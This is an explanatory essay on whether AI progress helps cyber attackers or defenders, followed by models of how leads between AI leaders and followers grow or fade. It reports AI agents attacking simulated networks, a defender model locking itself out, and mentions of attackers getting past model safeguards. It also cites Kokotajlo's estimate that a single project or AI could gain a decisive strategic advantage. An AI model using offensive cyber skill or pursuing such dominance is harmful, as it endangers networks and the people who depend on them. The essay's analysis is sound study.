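*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compares an AI agent's attacks on simulated networks with and without AI defenders, a comparison that AISI's ranges lack. The defenders strengthened the systems, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The researchers tried three arrangements: a single defender at a point the attacker was likely to pass through, a separate defender on every computer, and a central defender that controlled all the computers.

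| Network | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Test network of 6 computers | Every target captured | None |
| Test network of 30 computers | Every target captured | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 computers taken over | None |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 computers taken over | 6 of 13, at a third of the speed |

The results with a defender on the two test networks come from the most effective arrangement. Those sessions lasted only an hour, so the zeros show only that the defenders held out for that long. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours.

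A weaker model could sometimes defend as well as a stronger one. The researchers tested alias2-mini, a small model made by Alias Robotics, where several of them work. On the test networks, it captured nothing as an attacker but defended as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. In the company exercise, it noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did. But it then failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out of the systems it was protecting, and the attacker took over 11 computers, as many as with no defender.

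So a defender whose job is to apply known protections quickly may not need to match the attacker's general ability, but it may need to if it has to make difficult decisions during an attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that better models will strengthen both sides equally, which would keep such contests balanced. Their experiment does not test this, because it did not compare attackers and defenders across successive generations of models. They cite earlier contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time and neither role had a statistically significant advantage.

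*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) proposes using such contests to improve defences as well as measure them. One AI attacks a system, another repairs it, and they repeat the process. This is a small version of the simulated contests that Drexler wanted defenders to run before a dangerous AI appeared.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

AI has already helped defenders find and repair flaws outside the laboratory. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the speech and quotes Horne's view that AI lets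 people find and fix flaws "faster than ever".

A software maker's repair protects nobody until customers install it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company learns of 20 flaws a month in the software it uses and takes three months to install each repair. On average, it has 60 known flaws open at any time. If AI raises discovery to 200 a month and installation takes as long as before, the number rises to 600. To get back to 60, the company would have to install each repair in about nine days. It also cannot safely ignore the new discoveries, because attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes.

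In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders because defenders could not yet use it as freely, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Martin also reported that attacks had not yet risen to match the record numbers of repairs. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of them exploited a new kind of weakness, and many relied on cheap, openly available models. An organisation that leaves old flaws unrepaired is therefore exposed to attackers using models far behind the frontier, and a better model for finding new flaws will not help it much.

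After the December test, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many will struggle, because a faulty patch can bring down the system it is meant to protect. A defender's AI that crashes its own company's payroll has harmed its own side, while an attacker loses nothing if its AI does the same.

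People also still have to set up the searches and act on the results. When AISI used AI models to look for errors in its own cloud systems, it found several that it could correct, but the clearest results came from methods that required more human work. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that the British government has begun testing frontier models in real public-sector defence because simulations give only a limited understanding of how they perform there.

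### A head start for defenders

An AI developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before everyone else. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it restricted access to partners in critical industries. It also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

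The length of such a lead also depends on other developers. Less than a month after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on AISI's hardest set of individual hacking challenges, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI considered the difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In June, Anthropic itself released Claude Mythos 5, which was slightly better than the model it had restricted. A head start of a month or two is enough to find many flaws, but the company in the example above would still be installing the first repairs when the head start ended.

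Defenders face a later deadline when openly available models gain the same abilities, because no developer can withdraw those models or monitor their use. AISI found in 2025 that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber tasks, and a later comparison found a smaller gap. AISI warned that the smaller gap might not hold for the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

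OpenAI also offers defenders lasting access to abilities that it withholds from the public. Its Daybreak programme lets approved security workers use a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer requests, while OpenAI monitors their use. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened the safeguards for everyone else when it launched the model. This advantage can outlast a head start, but defenders lose it against any attacker who gets past the safeguards or obtains an equally good model without them.

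### Breaking HAWK before anyone relied on it

Defenders gain most from an attack when they discover it before anyone uses the system. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers, including Léo Ducas (Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI), meant it to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, 2026). NIST, the American standards agency, was considering it as a national standard and had advanced it to the third round of selection.

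On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had helped find an attack that roughly halved HAWK's effective strength. The work needed to break HAWK grows exponentially with its strength, so the attack reduces that work by far more than half. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

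The attack affected no working system because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Withdrawing HAWK took almost no effort, whereas a few years later companies might have had to replace it in millions of devices. The same skill would then have been much more useful to an attacker. It would also have been more useful if a hostile government had found the weakness first, kept quiet and waited for NIST to approve the scheme. The HAWK case therefore supports having people who will publish their findings attack schemes early, but it provides little evidence about who benefits from AI once a system is in use.

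### What a relative evaluation would have to measure

To find out whether progress in AI helps attackers or defenders, researchers would have to change the model on each side separately. The table below gives invented success rates for attacks on one network.

| | No active defender | Defender using last year's model | Defender using this year's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker using last year's model | 40% | 20% | 5% |
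| Attacker using this year's model | 100% | 70% | 10% |

Without a defender, upgrading the attacker raises its success rate from 40 to 100 percent, which is the kind of change AISI measured in 2026. With a defender, the rate starts at 20 percent and rises to 70 percent if only the attacker upgrades. If both sides upgrade, it falls to 10 percent, so the attacker has gained absolute power but lost relative power. If the rate after both upgrades had been 45 percent instead, progress on both sides would have helped the attacker, but the results without a defender would have been the same.

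Such a test should give each side the models it can use in practice. A criminal may have an open model several months old, while a hospital may have permission to use a better one but no staff to run it. Both sides also need realistic budgets, and attacks should start from outside the network in some runs and from a foothold inside it in others. AISI plans to test those two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

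To judge the defence, testers have to record more than the number of successful attacks, because a defender can reduce that number to zero by disconnecting every computer. They also have to record how much of the company's normal work continued, how often the defender raised a false alarm, and how long the defender took to notice the attacker, remove it and close the way in. For flaws in widely used software, the measured time should extend until customers have installed the repair, so a test lasting an hour or a day is too short.

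The number of possible targets also matters. Suppose only 5 percent of attacks on a defended network succeed, and each attempt costs $168. An attacker who tries 100 such networks spends $16,800 and has a 99 percent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. Those odds are good enough for a criminal gang that will extort money from any victim. They are much less useful to a government that wants to disable one particular power grid, because it has to keep attacking the same defenders, who can fix the weaknesses each failed attempt reveals.

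## What happens to a lead when everyone speeds up

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and each side's capability doubles every year. Six months is half a doubling, so the leader is 1.41 times as capable (the square root of 2). The six-month gap and the 1.41 ratio both stay the same while both sides keep growing at this rate, because under exponential growth a fixed time lead is also a fixed ratio. But if both sides speed up until their capability doubles every month, the gap, the ratio, or both must change.

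| | Time lead | Ratio lead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 6 months | 1.41 |
| Doubling every month, if the time lead holds | 6 months | 64 |
| Doubling every month, if the ratio lead holds | 2 weeks | 1.41 |

The outcome depends on what makes each side speed up. If each side speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough to help with research, the follower reaches that point six months after the leader. It stays six months behind, and the ratio rises sharply. If the cause reaches both sides on the same day, as a better chip or a published method might, they speed up together, so the ratio stays the same and the time lead shrinks.

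Gan (2026) gives a related example in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries agree to stop improving their AI while the follower is six months behind, but both keep installing computers. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because by then it would have sixteen times as much computing power.

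### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument assumed that the time lead would hold. It started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the AI transition will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo then asked how many years ahead a country would have needed to be, at some point in the past 300 years, to defeat everyone else, and settled on about 30. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If 30 years was enough then, 3 years should be enough in a world that moves 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, in one that moves 100 times as fast.

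There has been no war to test the 30-year figure against, because no great power has ever been that far ahead of all the others. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and the expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would keep its secrets better, because a single company leaks less than a whole economy and would need to keep them for only a few years, about as long as the American atomic monopoly lasted despite Soviet spies. The company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors already fund AI companies through years of losses.

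A common objection was that one project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered it with a model in which each project can use every public idea plus its own secret discoveries. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and no rival has more than 50. The rivals together may discover far more than the leader, but each can use at most 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If projects with more ideas make discoveries faster, the leader's stock of secret ideas will also grow faster than any rival's. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage this way.

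### A wind behind both cars

The growing hoard is a lead in ideas, but the argument depended on a lead in time. Kokotajlo later corrected this mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. That essay describes two identical cars that stay three seconds apart because each accelerates under its own power. Kokotajlo then adds a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of the front car's acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the rear car now covers it much sooner.

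Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader can use 110 ideas and the follower 100. In a normal year, each gains 9 public ideas and discovers about 1 of its own, so the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current total. Then progress everywhere becomes ten times faster. In the next year, each gains 90 public ideas, while the leader discovers 11 of its own and the follower 10. The lead grows from 10 ideas to 11, but the follower now gains 100 ideas a year, so it needs only about 40 days to reach the leader's current total.

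Kokotajlo still held that dominance requires a shorter lead when the world moves faster. If progress speeds up tenfold, the lead needed might still fall from 30 years to 3. A project that started with a 3-year lead and kept it would then be far enough ahead. But if nine-tenths of its progress comes from public ideas, its lead will shrink to about four months, leaving it almost as far from dominance as before. The *Review* says that keeping a 3-year lead through such a period is almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

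This correction weakens the case that a small project could become dominant more than it weakens the case for a large one, because a larger actor produces more of the speedup itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of the transition could probably become dominant, though the 30 percent figure is a guess. Christiano had also agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

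One reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas, which grows when everyone speeds up, rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and suggested checking whether the number of years a country needed to be ahead has fallen in proportion to the rise in new ideas per year. If it has, faster shared progress by itself neither helps nor harms the leader much. Faster progress that its rivals cannot use would help it.

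### Growth that feeds on itself

AI that improves AI could produce progress of that kind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a family of growth laws in which capability A improves at a speed of kA^r, where k is a constant and r determines how strongly capability feeds back into improvement. When r is 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. When r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential. When r is 2, it improves four times as fast, so growth is hyperbolic and the curve becomes vertical at a fixed date.

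If two sides follow the same growth law without affecting each other, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader, so the time lead is constant for any r. The ratio lead shrinks towards 1 if r is below 1, stays the same if r is 1, and grows if r is above 1.

Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought applies the hyperbolic case to national economies. At present, a country that doubles its output cannot use the money to double its workforce. With AGI and capable robots, it could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then become superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself keeps rising. In Davidson's illustration, a country that starts with output Y0 has, after t years, an output of

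Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Each country's percentage growth rate is k times its current output, so the larger economy grows faster. The table uses k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio lead | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 years |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 50 years |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 50 years |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 50 years |

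The leader grows by 2 percent a year at first and by 10 percent in year 40, when the follower is still growing by less than 2 percent. The leader's output reaches 10 in year 40, and the follower's reaches 10 in year 90, 50 years later. Under this formula, the leader's output would already have become infinite in year 50.

No economy can do that, and Ord explains one reason AI capability probably can't either. Every turn of the feedback loop takes time, because an AI has to design, train and test its successor. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a system would have to complete infinitely many turns, so the time per turn would have to fall towards zero quickly enough for them all to fit. Some improvements take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, but a better training method takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades.

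The ratio can rise sharply without any of this. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If that pattern continued, growth would be superexponential but would never reach infinity. The ratio between the leader and a follower three months behind on the same path would be about 3.4 after six months and about 9.2 after twelve.

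Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over the work. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, once the research loop cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off near some limit. If a follower stayed six months behind throughout, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's might rise from 1.41 to 64 and stay there for a while. Once the leader levelled off, the follower would catch up within six months. Because this enormous lead is temporary, it matters most if the leader can use it to do something lasting. Davidson suggests claiming the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that took most of the rest could stay ahead after losing its technological lead.

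All this assumes that growth rates keep rising, which is a stronger claim than that AI will raise them. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, finds that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate. But if two economies moved to a steady 18 percent a year on the same date, the ratio between their sizes would not change. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

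### Can the rest of the world keep up?

Davidson's formula treats each country as if it were alone in the world, and most of the essay tests what happens without that assumption. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so their growth depends on the bloc's size. If the United States starts with an output of 1 and the rest of the world trades as a single bloc with an output of 3, the formula gives outputs of 1.4 and 30 after thirty years. The American share would fall from 25 percent to less than 5. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it cuts the others off.

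Davidson considers it possible for the United States to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 percent of the total. It could also pass one half by acting with its allies.

Even a country with most of the world's output cannot make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company with no real competitor, and on many other specialised suppliers. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if output later doubled at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to bargain for better terms.

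In an exchange of comments with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that a company with superhuman AI could get around ASML by hiring its staff, buying from its suppliers or stealing its data. Davidson replied that much of the knowledge is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection, and that replacing ASML would take many months. ASML could use those months to make a deal with the company in second place. A supplier's power to resist therefore depends on the length of the time lead, since it can wait out a lead of six months but perhaps not one of five years.

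Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technology that a leader has to discover. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting what others had invented. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that performance improved when the model had more computing time to reach an answer. The announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

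Trade would spread the technology too. American AI companies would want to sell their services wherever there were factories and workers to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. German workers, instructed by American AI, might build the new robots in German factories. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies. Davidson therefore concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep the technology from spreading.

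Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that people would still copy at human speed. If AI made one country's research 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products. Leaks would also become rarer as AI systems replaced the researchers who might talk. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI as well, so copying should speed up along with invention.

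In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and it copies more when the gap between them is wider. The gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the speed of the follower's own research, divided by the rate of copying. The figures below are invented, and a "level" is any fixed step in capability.

| | Leader's speed (levels a month) | Follower's own research (levels a month) | Levels copied a month, per level of gap | Gap | Time behind |
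|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 levels | 8 months |
| Research ten times faster | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 80 levels | 8 months |
| Research and copying ten times faster | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 levels | 24 days |

Kokotajlo expected something like the second row and Davidson something closer to the third. Kokotajlo had been picturing a world in which only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson had been picturing followers whose AI was slightly worse or rented from the leader. Once they had clarified this, they agreed that the length of the lead was crucial. Davidson estimated that, in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He accepted that Germany might then be unable to copy American products in time.

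Copying also becomes less useful as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. This is why Gan's follower, which starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying, needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Diffusion can prevent a lead from growing without limit, but a follower that does little research of its own will close the last part of the gap slowly.

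Kokotajlo went further than Davidson and argued that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world from a six-month head start if nobody attacked or blockaded it, because six months at 100 times the normal speed is worth 50 years. This is the same conversion as in 2019, but with a reason to think that the speedup would no longer reach those behind. Davidson doubted that factories could multiply fast enough. He thought software improvements would eventually run out, rivals would then obtain equally good AI, and whoever had more physical capital (factories, machines and robots) would win.

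The world has about $400 trillion of that capital. In Davidson's example, a company buys $1 trillion of it and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. The company's capital would have to double every month to exceed the world's total, reaching $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson later thought this too pessimistic, because the company would have better AI than the estimate assumed by the time the race began, but still considered success unlikely.

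Davidson's last objection is that breaking away sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can abandon the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so people who foresaw this might refuse to join the first breakaway. The worry is reasonable for a loose alliance, but Davidson points out that a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away, and that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together.

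### Ten years behind

Countries can fall behind without anyone trying to outgrow them. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The technology of the Industrial Revolution reached Mali late, while the leading countries were accelerating. The essay compares this to a bicycle race in which one rider is 30 seconds ahead. When the leader starts downhill, the distance between the riders grows, although both are pedalling equally hard.

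Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the mathematics. Machines gradually take over the tasks that people do now, and over 15 years this raises growth in rich countries from 2 to 18 percent a year. Poorer countries get the same boost 10 years later. The model compares a poorer country's income with what it would have been without the delay. The ratio between the two widens until year 25, when the delayed country finally receives the full boost, and then stays at

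e^(BD)

where B is the full boost to annual growth and D is the delay. With a B of 0.16 and a D of 10, the ratio is 4.95. Both numbers matter a great deal, as the formula shows when the delay or the amount of automation changes.

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Final growth rate | Income ratio, 5-year delay | Income ratio, 10-year delay | Income ratio, 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
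| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

The delay comes mainly from costs. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but loses a great deal if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest and often lack reliable electricity. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poorer country, and their cost halves every three years, they take about ten years to become worth buying there.

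In this calculation, faster progress could also help the follower. If the cost of machines halved every year instead, the delay would fall to 3.3 years and the final income ratio to 1.7. According to the technical note, this makes its most extreme case, a fast takeoff with a long delay, hard to justify.

The central estimate of ten years is based on how earlier technologies spread. Latham-Proença uses a study of 25 technologies by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in which slow-adopting countries got personal computers, mobile phones and the internet 6 to 8 years after fast-adopting ones, and then used new technologies less intensively. Early evidence on AI is similar. Anthropic (2025) found that AI use rises strongly with a country's income, and warned that this could reverse the convergence in living standards of recent decades. But chatting with an AI model is much cheaper than automating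 a factory, so figures on AI use are little help in estimating how long factory automation will take.

The boost is even less certain than the delay. The 18 percent comes from another economic model and assumes that robots can do nearly all physical work. In the most cautious of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. With a boost that small, a ten-year delay would leave a country only about 5 percent poorer than it could have been. The model also leaves out trade, and it assumes that poorer countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones, although many never adopted earlier technologies as fully.

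After year 25, the income gap again depends on the growth law. It stays fixed if growth remains high everywhere, and keeps widening if growth continues to accelerate. If the boost fades, the gap closes, because the poorer country is still growing quickly after the leaders have slowed down.

### Richer with one percent of the world

By the model's central figures, the delayed country's income per person rises about fivefold in 25 years, from $4,200 to about $22,000, while incomes in the rich countries rise more than twentyfold. The delayed country's absolute power has grown but its relative power has fallen sharply, so it is better off by the first measure and worse off by the second.

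Suppose a country produces 25 percent of world output. If its output grows tenfold while the world economy grows 250-fold, its share falls to 1 percent. But if its population has not changed, its people are ten times richer on average. They can afford better food, medicine and housing, and none of this depends on how rich foreigners are.

A country that becomes ten times richer may still lose access to things whose supply cannot grow, if other countries grow faster. Suppose its share of world income falls from 25 percent to 1 percent. If every country spends the same fraction of its income on a rare mineral, its share of the mineral falls equally, so it gets a twenty-fifth of what it had before. A country that owns the mineral would gain as the price rises, so what a small economy owns could matter more than what it produces.

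The greater danger is that a rival might take what the country has. On Powell's account of relative gains, a shrinking share is a threat to the extent that others can use their lead to impose losses on the country behind. A rival with the other 99 percent of world output could match the country's entire output with about 1 percent of its own. It could build a larger army, buy the country's main companies or pay the country's officials more than their government does, all for a small share of its output.

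It is less clear whether the rival would choose to conquer the country. Conquest would add only about 1 percent to the rival's economy, so it would lose more than it gained from a war that destroyed more than that. This protects a country that can do serious damage in return. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot simply impose its will there. A country with no such deterrent would have to rely on the rival's restraint, or on being too poor to be worth conquering. Poverty would not protect it if it had something the rival badly wanted, such as a rare mineral or the only factory that makes an essential machine.

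France conquered what is now Mali in the late nineteenth century, when industrial weapons had made conquest easy. The income gap between Mali and the richest countries is now far wider than it was in 1800, but Mali has been independent since 1960. The size of the gap alone would not have predicted either outcome.

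## A model of when leads grow or fade

Davidson and Kokotajlo both started from how fast a leader could grow, then argued about how far copying by rivals would hold it back. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND report, leaves out absolute growth and models only the gaps between a leading and a following bloc of countries. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself, so that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance within the relevant time. The definition does not mention the size of the lead or any level of AI capability, so a bloc only 10 percent richer than its rival may have this advantage, while a bloc five times as rich lacks it if the gap is closing.

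### Four gaps and three equations

The first gap is in technology quality (T), which is how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work. The second is in deployment (D), which is how much AI labour a bloc has added to its human workforce. The third is in hardware (H), which is the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI. The fourth is in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

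Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio lead. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Adding logarithms multiplies ratios, which keeps the formula for the income gap (Y) simple. If investment responds quickly to new opportunities, Y = T + D, so a leader with twice the technology quality and 1.5 times the effective labour per person has three times the income. If investment responds slowly, a sudden doubling of the leader's productivity multiplies its income by only 1.6 at first. The rest of the increase comes as the leader builds more capital.

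Three equations give the yearly change in the gaps:

Change in T = aT + βD + boost

Change in D = bD + ρT − τ(D − H) + boost

Change in H = cH + μY + boost

Each boost is a temporary outside advantage for the leader, such as better research institutions or lighter regulation. The τ term applies only when D is larger than H, because the leader then wants to run more AI than its hardware lead allows. In that case, H also replaces D in the first equation, because a bloc learns only from the AI it runs.

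| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| a | How fast a technology gap widens (if positive) or fades (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| b | The same for a deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| c | The same for a hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a deployment lead improves technology, through learning from use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
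| μ | How much an income lead adds to the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Boosts | Outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

A negative a represents everything that helps followers catch up in technology, such as published research and imitation. When a is −0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. A positive a represents AI that speeds up AI research, so a leader with better technology pulls away faster.

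### When a lead fades

Once the boosts have ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if two conditions hold:

a + b < 0 and ab > βρ

The first condition is that the two gaps' effects on themselves, added together, tend to make the gaps fade. The second condition compares this fading with the loop between the gaps, in which deployment improves technology and better technology brings more deployment. Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show this comparison.

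| Case | a | b | β | ρ | ab | βρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.005 | The gap closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | The gap widens |

In the scaling wall case, a deployment gap of 1 adds 0.05 a year to the technology gap, which loses a quarter of its size each year. The gain and loss balance at a technology gap of 0.2, which can support a deployment gap of only 0.08. The loop therefore sustains 8 percent of the original deployment gap, and the lead fades.

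In the flywheel case, a deployment gap of 1 can support a technology gap of 4.5, which can support a deployment gap of about 20. The lead grows even though AI does not improve itself and both gaps would fade quickly if the feedback between them stopped. A familiar example on a smaller scale is a company that learns a great deal from its customers and wins more customers with each improvement.

If a is positive, the lead always grows within Sytsma's ranges, because b is always negative there, so ab is negative and cannot exceed βρ. An intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient for a decisive economic advantage in this model, but the flywheel case shows that it is not necessary.

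In *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (2022), Alonso, Berg and colleagues had already found another way for countries to diverge without self-improving AI. In their model, rich countries use more robots to begin with, because they have higher wages and more of the capital that robots work with, so they gain more whenever robots improve. If capital can cross borders, it flows towards the richer country.

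### Hardware as a brake and as a moat

If hardware were plentiful, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's in the flywheel case would be squared about once a year. A leader with twice the follower's income would have about 4 times as much after one year, 17 times after two, and nearly 290 times after three. The leader would run short of chips and electricity long before then.

In a shortage, deployment is tied to hardware, so the feedback loop has to run through income. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. If investment responds quickly, the lead now grows when βμ exceeds a(c + μ). In the flywheel case, where c is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but its logarithm takes about four and a half years to double instead of one year.

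Another of Sytsma's cases, the stable gap, has weaker feedback. Its ab is 0.0225 and its βρ is 0.08, so the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. When hardware is scarce, the comparison is 0.01 against 0.015, and the lead fades. The gap takes about 32 years to halve, so a government watching for a decade or two would see little change in the lead.

Scarce hardware thus slows the leader, but it can also protect a lead if the leader can afford to expand faster than anyone else. In a summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma applies this to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that appeared to match American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. More efficient methods can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

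Slow investment matters less. When hardware is plentiful, it delays the growth of the income gap but does not affect whether the lead grows or fades, because ordinary capital does not feed back into technology or deployment.

### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs differed in how quickly investment responded and in whether the boosts lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. These durations are how long the leader receives outside help, not time leads, and the resulting lead also depends on the size of the boost. Before counting any feedback, a technology boost of 0.5 that lasts a year puts the leader about 65 percent ahead, and a boost of 1 that lasts two years puts it about seven times ahead.

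| Length of the boost | Lead fades, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap by year 20, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap by year 20, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold after 20 years. The leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower by then. A bloc that starts level with its rival has to outgrow it by about 26 percentage points a year to become a hundred times richer in 20 years.

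A longer boost produced more hundredfold gaps but hardly changed the share of runs in which the lead faded. This is because, in the equations, the feedback and the hardware limits determine whether a lead grows or fades, while a head start mainly affects the size of the lead that gets multiplied.

The shares in the table depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't mean that a decisive economic advantage has about a 50 percent chance of happening. Sytsma made the ranges deliberately wide and treated every value within them as equally likely. Since a runs from −0.30 to 0.50, about 62 percent of the draws have a positive a, and the lead grows in all of those. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only 25 percent of the draws would have had a positive a, and the shares in the table would look very different.

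Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from estimates of how far AI could speed up software research. The calculation assumes that AI makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2. The calculation gives a fixed speed at which the technology gap widens, but the model multiplies a by the gap, so the two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the model makes the lead grow faster than the calculation supports.

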